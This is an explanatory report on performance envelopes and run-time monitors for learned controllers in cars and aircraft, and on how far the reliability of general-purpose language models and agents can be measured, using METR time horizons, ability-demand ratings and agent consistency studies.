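These crashes cannot show how often the detection system fails, because a timely warning that prevents a crash produces no report. There could also have been more than nine failures, since NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent in July, therefore asks for the miles driven each month in each mode. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise, how far away the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how much time passes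 between an obstruction coming into view, its detection, the alert and the system's disengagement. Engineers could use the answers to begin writing a performance envelope for the system.

NHTSA has alleged a defect but has not yet established one. The investigation covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. The agency says the drivers may not have known that the car had reached conditions it could not handle. A supervising driver can slow down or take over in fog, but may not do so if relying on the car to warn when it cannot detect what is ahead.

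On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi detected flooding on a Texas road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down, but still drove into the deep water. According to the recall documents, quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), the cars may slow but not stop on faster roads after detecting a lane that could be impassable. Waymo recalled up to 3,791 vehicles and tightened the weather limits for its service while its engineers worked on a permanent fix, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

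### Enforcing limits from outside

Run-time assurance gives the job of enforcing limits to parts that do not depend on the learned component. A typical design for a learned controller works as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as a steering angle or an amount of thrust.
2. A monitor measures the state of the vehicle, such as its speed, height and distance from obstacles.
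3. A switching rule calculates whether a simpler fallback controller could still keep the vehicle within its limits if the learned controller stayed in charge until the next check.
4. If so, the learned controller's command goes ahead. If not, the fallback controller takes over.

For the limits the monitor covers, engineers need to show only that the monitor, the rule and the fallback work, not that the learned controller behaves well at every point. The controller's scattered failures therefore matter much less. The fallback can be slow, uncomfortable and inefficient, as long as it is simple enough to test thoroughly or prove correct.

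The rule has to switch before the vehicle reaches the limit, while the fallback can still prevent the vehicle from crossing it. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, this distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where *v* is the car's speed, *t* is the delay before braking begins and *a* is the deceleration. The car covers *vt* during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking.

Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 30 metres per second (67 mph). The monitor, the switch and the brakes together take half a second to respond, and the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared on a dry road. It covers 15 metres during the delay and 75 metres while braking, so the fallback must take over at least 90 metres from an obstacle. The table shows how this distance changes under other assumptions.

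| Situation | Delay | Distance during delay | Braking distance | Switching distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.5 s | 15 m | 75 m | 90 m |
| Dry road, learned controller accelerates at 3 m/s² during the delay | 0.5 s | 15 m | 83 m | 98 m |
| Dry road, a person has to take over | 2 s | 60 m | 75 m | 135 m |
| Wet road, with half the deceleration | 0.5 s | 15 m | 150 m | 165 m |

The row with the accelerating car matters because the learned controller may accelerate, which is the worst case, just before the safety rule intervenes. A cautious designer would therefore use 98 metres on a dry road, plus an allowance for errors in the measured speed and distance. A rule that always allowed for a wet road would be safer still, but on a dry road it would intervene 75 metres earlier than the basic calculation requires.

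The same formula gives a speed limit for poor visibility. If fog prevents the car from detecting obstacles more than 60 metres away, it has to be able to stop within that distance. With a half-second delay on a dry road, the limit is 24 metres per second (54 mph). If a person has to take over and needs two seconds, the limit falls to about 17 metres per second (39 mph). A warning immediately before a crash therefore does little to help even an attentive driver.

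### Learned controllers in the X-62A

Since late 2022, the US Air Force has flown learned controllers in the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 fighter that its Test Pilot School uses to try out flight controls. The flights were part of a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In December 2022, four organisations loaded their controllers into the aircraft and flew them against simulated opponents with simulated weapons, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The programme's manager reported no major problems but noted some differences from the simulation results. In September 2023, a learned controller flew a practice dogfight against a human pilot.

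The Air Current reports that the aircraft's safety system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controls, stabilises the aircraft and then hands it over to a human safety pilot, so the pilot does not have to react instantly. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, says the situation still seems to get worse at first, then slowly improves.

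The safety system dates from the late 1990s, when it protected the aircraft from other kinds of experimental controls. The school upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022 to run learned models but did not change the safety trips. They could stay the same because the limits describe what the aircraft may do, whatever is controlling it. Gray calls the learned controllers "completely unproven", yet he rates every test flight with them as no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

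The flights are good evidence that engineers can let an unproven controller fly without trusting it, but much weaker evidence that the controllers are reliable. If a controller repeatedly approached a limit, it would trip the safety system and the aircraft would still land safely. To assess a controller, testers would need to count how often it tripped the safety system and study the causes, much as Joslin proposes to do with pilots' interventions.

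The X-62A also has an unusually good fallback. Its safety pilot is a trained test pilot who expects the controller to fail, and the aircraft flies in planned tests. A Tesla driver is also a human fallback, but one who has let the car drive for an hour is much less prepared to take over.

### Ordinary flight envelope protection

Airliners have used a related method for decades to limit a human pilot rather than a learned controller. Flight envelope protection stops a pilot's commands from taking the aircraft beyond its structural or aerodynamic limits. The Airbus A320 was the first airliner with full protection of this kind. If its pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the flight computers raise the nose only as far as they can without stalling the wing.

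An X-62A safety trip takes control away from the experimental controller, whereas the A320's protection lets the pilot keep flying and only limits the pilot's commands. In an emergency, the pilot can therefore demand the most the aircraft can safely give without having to judge where the limit is. When US Airways Flight 1549 lost both engines in 2009 and came down on the Hudson River, the captain could pull the sidestick fully back just before touchdown without risking a stall.

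The objection to protection that pilots cannot override is that they may occasionally need to exceed a limit. In 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747, rolled over and fell into a near-vertical dive. The crew recovered with a pull of about 5.5 g, more than twice the design limit, which damaged the tail but saved the aircraft. Full protection would have prevented that pull, though Airbus replied that it would also have prevented the dive. Boeing chose a compromise for its 777, letting pilots override the protection by using extra force on the controls.

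The argument for an override is weaker for a learned controller. The crew of Flight 006 had good reason to think that exceeding the limit was better than hitting the sea. Designers would need strong evidence before letting a learned controller make the same judgement, and with that evidence they might not need the monitor.

Protection also covers only the limits its designers included. A system that restricted only speed and load factor would have allowed the rudder reversals on Flight 587, because both were within their limits.

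### What interventions cost

Every intervention takes away some of the service the learned component was meant to provide. For the runway network, the three checks together rejected about 39 percent of the images the network had got right. A landing system that receives many images a second could tolerate that rate if the rejections were scattered, but fog lasts across many images, so rejections are likely to come in long runs, and the aircraft may have to break off its approach. If each image instead had an independent 41 percent chance of rejection, only about one in 8,000 sequences of ten images would have all ten rejected.

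Waymo makes a similar trade-off when it suspends its service in bad weather. In May 2026 it paused its taxis in five southern US cities because the cars had trouble avoiding flooded streets. When heavy rain later flooded parts of the San Francisco Bay Area, it stopped service there too, as CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports. The company can easily enforce such a restriction by checking the weather and switching off a whole fleet at once, but this also stops rides on dry streets.

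The same storm showed that stopping is not always a safe fallback. One Waymo car temporarily blocked a flooded junction in San Francisco, and another sat disabled on a flooded stretch of a main road. A stopped car can obstruct an ambulance or be hit from behind, although stopping is often the best choice. An aircraft cannot stop, so its fallback system must be able to fly it. The helicopter weight estimator is an easier case. If it rejects an input, the crew can go back to adding up weights.

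A monitor can also cause an accident by intervening when it should not. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a system called MCAS pushed the nose down when the angle of attack appeared to be too high. Faulty readings activated it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and sent both aircraft into dives that the crews could not stop. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Switching protection off when the measurements disagree also has dangers. In 2009, ice probably blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to a mode without stall protection. The crew then stalled the aircraft without realising it, and everyone on board died. The fallback was a trained crew, but they had to take over suddenly, at night and with unreliable instruments. Engineers therefore have to test the fallback in the conditions that cause the switch,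 which are often worse than those of ordinary use.

### What a monitor of speed and load misses

The X-62A's safety system can work without information about the learned controller's inner workings because its limits apply to quantities that instruments can measure. It would be much less useful if the danger came from a misread image. If a runway detector placed the runway 50 metres left of its true position, the aircraft could fly a smooth approach to the wrong place at the right speed, with a load factor close to 1 g, without crossing any of its limits.

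The switching rule for the car has the same weakness if it gets its distances from the learned component. A stationary truck is 80 metres ahead, and the car needs 90 metres to stop. If the camera component misses the truck and the next object it detects is 300 metres away, the rule will use 300 metres as the distance and calculate that the car has plenty of room.

To catch such an error, the monitor needs another source of information about the same thing. For the runway, it could compare the camera's estimate of the aircraft's position with one from satellite navigation and reject the camera's estimate if the two are too far apart. For the truck, it could use radar. Dario and colleagues warn that such a check is difficult for many vision tasks, because designers have no straightforward alternative to a neural network.

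The other sensor can still help if it does only part of the job. A radar can detect something solid 80 metres ahead without identifying it as a truck, and that is enough to trigger the brakes. But it may also react to a metal sign above the road, so designers face the same trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms when they set its threshold. A second camera would be a weaker check, since fog or glare that blinds one camera is likely to blind the other.

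## Whether general-purpose models can be given an envelope

A runway detector and a helicopter weight estimator each do one job, so engineers can list the conditions in which they should work. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose model. A large language model, which is trained to predict how a passage of text continues and then to follow instructions, may translate a letter for one user and look for an error in a proof for the next.

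The range of possible inputs is far too large to divide into bins. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. Almost all are gibberish, but nobody has a rule that picks out the sensible ones. A user can easily see a question's length, language and subject, but questions that match on all three can still differ greatly in difficulty.

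An obvious alternative variable is how difficult people find a task. An employer who has seen a new clerk handle complicated invoices usually assumes the clerk can handle simple ones, and driving examiners reason similarly. If the same inference held for language models, an operator could limit a model to tasks that most people find easy.

### The jagged frontier

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, describes an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write instructions for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most capable model available in June 2023. About half of the consultants developed ideas for a new product, and the rest worked on a business problem using company data and interviews.

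| Average result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score, product tasks | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Correct answers, business problem | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Coherence score, business problem | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

GPT-4 improved consultants' product work but made them more likely to get the business problem wrong. Of those who used GPT-4, 60 percent of the consultants who had received the overview solved the problem correctly, compared with 71 percent of those who had not, although chance could explain the difference. Answers written with GPT-4 also scored higher for coherence, so readers could not rely on how well an answer was written to judge whether it was correct.

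Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. The experiment shows that such tasks exist but does not measure how common they are. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, writes in *centaurs and cyborgs* that they chose the business problem to exploit the model's blind spots and found it hard to find a suitable one.

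### Errors on easy questions

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked for a range of easy questions that models always get right. They tested 32 models from three families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging text. They rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on the percentage of people expected to fail it, and tried 15 wordings for each kind of question.

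Accuracy fell as questions became harder for people, so difficulty for people was a useful guide to the models' average performance. But models still made errors on the easiest questions. The only exception was GPT-4 in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60 percent at the lowest difficulty level. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions.

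Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that can add 50-digit numbers. It may fail when a user types "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed when the user types "3913 + 92 =".

A model could still be safe to use if it declined questions it could not answer, but the newer models in the study did this less than the older ones. Early models often gave no usable answer, whereas GPT-4 almost always answered and was sometimes wrong. People who checked the answers accepted many wrong ones. They were reliable only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which anyone can quickly verify.

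These models date from 2020 to 2023, and none used outside tools or the long written reasoning that later became common. In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same faults in four newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because these examples were hand-picked, they show that the faults persisted but not how often they occurred.

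By late 2026, models' performance was also uneven across kinds of professional work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found continued rapid progress on tasks such as coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are hard for people too, so these results do not show that current models fail at easy work.

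### Task length as an axis

METR's best-known measure replaces a person's opinion of difficulty with the time a person needs. The 50 percent time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model should complete half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains how METR calculates it:

1. People complete each task, and METR records how long they take.
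2. The model attempts each task about eight times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.

The curve can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here, *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, *h* is the 50 percent horizon (the value of *t* at which the success rate is one half), and *k* determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

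METR puts the 50 percent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, at 16 hours or more. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a weaker source, gives its 80 percent horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes. If the 50 percent horizon is exactly 16 hours, *k* is about 0.84, because (t/h)^k must be 1/4 at a success rate of 80 percent. The same curve can then give the task length for any other success rate.

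The results below are illustrative, because they extend a fitted curve well beyond the two published values. The first row uses those values, and the others apply if the true 50 percent horizon is longer than the published one.

| 50% success | 80% success | 95% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 3 h 6 min | 29 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 24 hours | 3 h 6 min | 19 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
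| 32 hours | 3 h 6 min | 13 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 32 hours | 6 h 12 min | 59 minutes | 8 minutes |

If the 50 percent horizon lengthens while the 80 percent horizon stays the same, the curve becomes flatter, so the 95 and 99 percent horizons shorten. If the 50 and 80 percent horizons both double, as in the last row, the other two also double.

Both ends of the curve are uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used for Mythos Preview. Only 31 of those 228 tasks take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). With 31 independent tasks, a measured success rate of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

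At the other end, showing a failure rate below 1 percent would take about 300 independent tasks without a failure, by the 3/*n* rule. METR had fewer tasks than that across all lengths. Running each task eight times does not solve this, because eight attempts at one task give little information about other tasks.

The logistic curve also assumes that success approaches 100 percent as tasks get shorter. But if a model fails on 2 percent of tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as misreading an instruction, it can never reach 99 percent and so has no 99 percent horizon. Zhou and colleagues found errors on easy questions, which suggests that this is a real possibility.

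*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to distrust the two right-hand columns. Fithian reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. If that is also true of Mythos Preview, its success rates on 4-minute and 29-minute tasks should be similar, not 99 and 95 percent.

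Fithian's more flexible curves also predicted results better in cross-validation, in which researchers fit a curve to part of the data and test it on the rest. This is evidence about tasks like METR's, which come from software work and have results a computer can check, but it is much weaker evidence about other jobs.

Data from inside companies suggest that the measure is a poor guide to performance on ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's measurements with OpenAI's data on its staff's use of AI. From June to October 2026, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer must be able to mark them.

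A horizon also depends on how people run the model. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models that had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. On its 43 benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a 50 percent horizon of only about three minutes. The tasks differ from METR's, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. But a stated horizon should specify whether the model may write out its reasoning and which tools it has, much as an aircraft's envelope specifies the flap setting.

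Task length is useful as an envelope variable because a manager can often estimate how long a job would take an employee. But a time horizon does not define a region in which performance is acceptable at every point. Even if the 29-minute figure is right, the model would fail on one in 20 tasks of that length, and a manager could not tell which one from length alone.

### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

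Two tasks can take a person equally long but require different abilities. Annotated-Demand-Levels (ADeLe), which *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced, therefore rates each task on several scales. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes these as scales of the knowledge and thinking that a fully competent person or machine would need. The method works as follows:

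1. Researchers write a rubric for each scale, with a description of each level.
2. Language models use the rubrics to rate questions from many public benchmarks.
3. The researchers run the model they want to study on these questions and record its successes and failures.
4. They train an assessor, a separate program that uses the ratings to predict whether the model will get a new question right.

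Suppose two office tasks each take a person 20 minutes, and someone has rated them on scales from 0 to 5. The scales and ratings are invented.

| Task | Knowledge | Reasoning | Keeping track of details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a clause in a contract | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Match 200 invoices with payments | 1 | 2 | 5 |

If a model usually succeeds up to level 4 in knowledge and reasoning but only up to level 3 in keeping track of details, the ratings predict success with the contract and failure with the invoices. A time horizon would give the same prediction for both. The ratings are also available before the model starts work, as a pilot can read the airspeed before reaching a limit.

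This makes demand ratings a promising way to group failures by a few measurable variables, as engineers did with the Electra. But the assessor's accuracy on new questions from familiar benchmarks is only modest evidence, because those questions resemble the ones it learned from. A harder test is to leave whole benchmarks out of its training and see how well it predicts results on them.

Even a good assessor could not anticipate every failure. "Add 3913 and 92" and "3913 + 92 =" require the same knowledge and reasoning, so they should receive nearly the same ratings and predicted chance of success. If the model gets only one of them right, the difference cannot be explained by the ratings. *General Scales* includes a separate analysis of what makes performance unpredictable.

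Coverage is another problem, as it was for aircraft collision avoidance. One version of the assessor uses 11 broad dimensions. Five levels for each would give about 49 million combinations, and testers would have no results for most of them.

### Repeating the same task

Testers can also measure whether a model behaves the same way each time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models as agents, using software that connected each model to tools and let it act over many steps. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test that involves web searches and files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

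They measured four main properties:

- **Consistency:** whether the agent gets the same result when it attempts a task five times.
- **Robustness:** whether it still succeeds when testers reword the instructions, change data formats or make some tools fail.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence after each task matches its actual success.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks rules, for example by refunding too much, and how serious the harm is.

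They left safety out of the overall reliability score, because an average could hide rare but severe failures.

An agent that succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task has an outcome consistency of (2p − 1)². Over five attempts, it scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times.

Consistency matters because agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. Suppose agent A always succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 20, while agent B succeeds on any task with probability 0.8. If each agent attempts every task five times, A succeeds all five times on 80 tasks and B on only about 33. If A's failures have something in common, testers can find it and exclude such tasks. They cannot do this for B, because it is equally likely to fail on any task.

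Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the final scores, which use a corrected consistency formula. All measures except accuracy run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest of 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Telling successes from failures | 0.54 | 0.75 |

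The last row shows how often an agent was more confident about the success when given a pair of one success and one failure. Guessing would score 0.5. The most accurate agent scored only 0.54, so its confidence was almost useless for deciding which answers to check.

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Most agents handled tool failures and format changes well, but rewording an instruction still made many of them less accurate.

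The results cover only two benchmarks, each with one way of connecting the models to tools, and different software might give different results. They also describe behaviour only on tasks the agents have attempted. The agents' confidence comes closest to a prediction for a new task, but each agent reports it only after finishing, which is too late to prevent an error such as issuing a refund to the wrong customer.

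### What developers state in system cards

Developers often release a model with a system card, a document that describes the model's tests, abilities and risks. The card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a score of 93.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, according to an online discussion of *claude mythos preview system card*. The card for another Anthropic model, Haiku 5.5, reported that the company's progress had become 1.7 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

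A customer cannot tell from the 93.9 percent, or from any other test score, under what conditions the model is dependable. Some of the failures in the other 6.1 percent may be due to faults in the test. One participant in the discussion thought that no model could get close to 100 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and that nobody knew the highest achievable score.

Rules on use and general warnings do not substitute for a performance envelope. A ban on writing malicious software limits what customers may do, but it is not evidence that the model performs well at anything else. A warning that a model sometimes invents facts is useful, but it applies to almost every task, so a user cannot tell from it where to stop relying on the model.

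An entry closer to a performance envelope might read: "The model copies the total correctly from at least 99 percent of typed, single-currency invoices of up to two pages." The developer would need to test the model on several hundred invoices from the customer's usual mix. The customer could then check that an invoice meets each condition before using the model. But the claim would still be an average-case one and would cover only one of the model's many possible uses.

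The company that builds a product on a general-purpose model can usually state such limits better than the model's developer can. An airline can restrict a customer-service agent to bookings and refunds, give it a fixed set of tools and send other requests to staff. Reliability has improved more on τ-bench than on GAIA, whose tasks are less structured, which is consistent with this approach. But customers can word their requests however they like, so the airline would have to test many wordings of each type of request.

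### Whether better models will make limits unnecessary

Rabanser and colleagues note that current models are far from perfect. They accept that a model that was always right would also be consistent and would need no warnings about its errors, which is why some people expect the question to disappear as models improve.

The growth of time horizons supports the optimistic view. The length of tasks that leading models can complete has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America. If that rate continued and the curve for Mythos Preview kept its shape, its illustrative 99 percent horizon would grow from 4 minutes to 16 hours in about 31 months. Reaching 99.9 percent on 16-hour tasks would take about 16 more months.

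Progress may even be speeding up. Infobae reports METR's estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR cautions that the tasks behind the estimate are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement.

The evidence from less tidy work is weaker. Naam's comparison suggests that the four-month doubling does not carry over to real research, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, argues more generally that benchmark scores have risen without any guarantee of performance in use. He wants the same input to always produce the same output. That seems too strict for tasks with many good answers, but a safety-critical system would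 need something close to it.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in *New Paper* that models working alone in high-stakes settings need to be right 99.9 to 99.999 percent of the time before unpredictable errors stop mattering. The most accurate agent in their tests was wrong on 20 percent of tasks, so its error rate would have to fall by a factor of at least 200. This probably overstates the gap for everyday work, because researchers choose difficult tasks for benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the last, so they reject the forecast of perfect reliability in three years that a straight line through their data would give.

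Higher reliability would not remove the need for limits. Airliners are extremely reliable, but only within their envelopes, so pilots still have to obey a maximum speed.

People also tend to give better models harder work. Zhou and colleagues point out that early language models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, so nobody relied on them for arithmetic. People began to rely on them once they were usually right, and the remaining errors mattered only after that. Similarly, a company satisfied with a model's work on half-hour tasks may start giving it tasks that take a person eight hours. On the illustrative curve for Mythos Preview, the success rate would then fall from about 95 percent to 64 percent.
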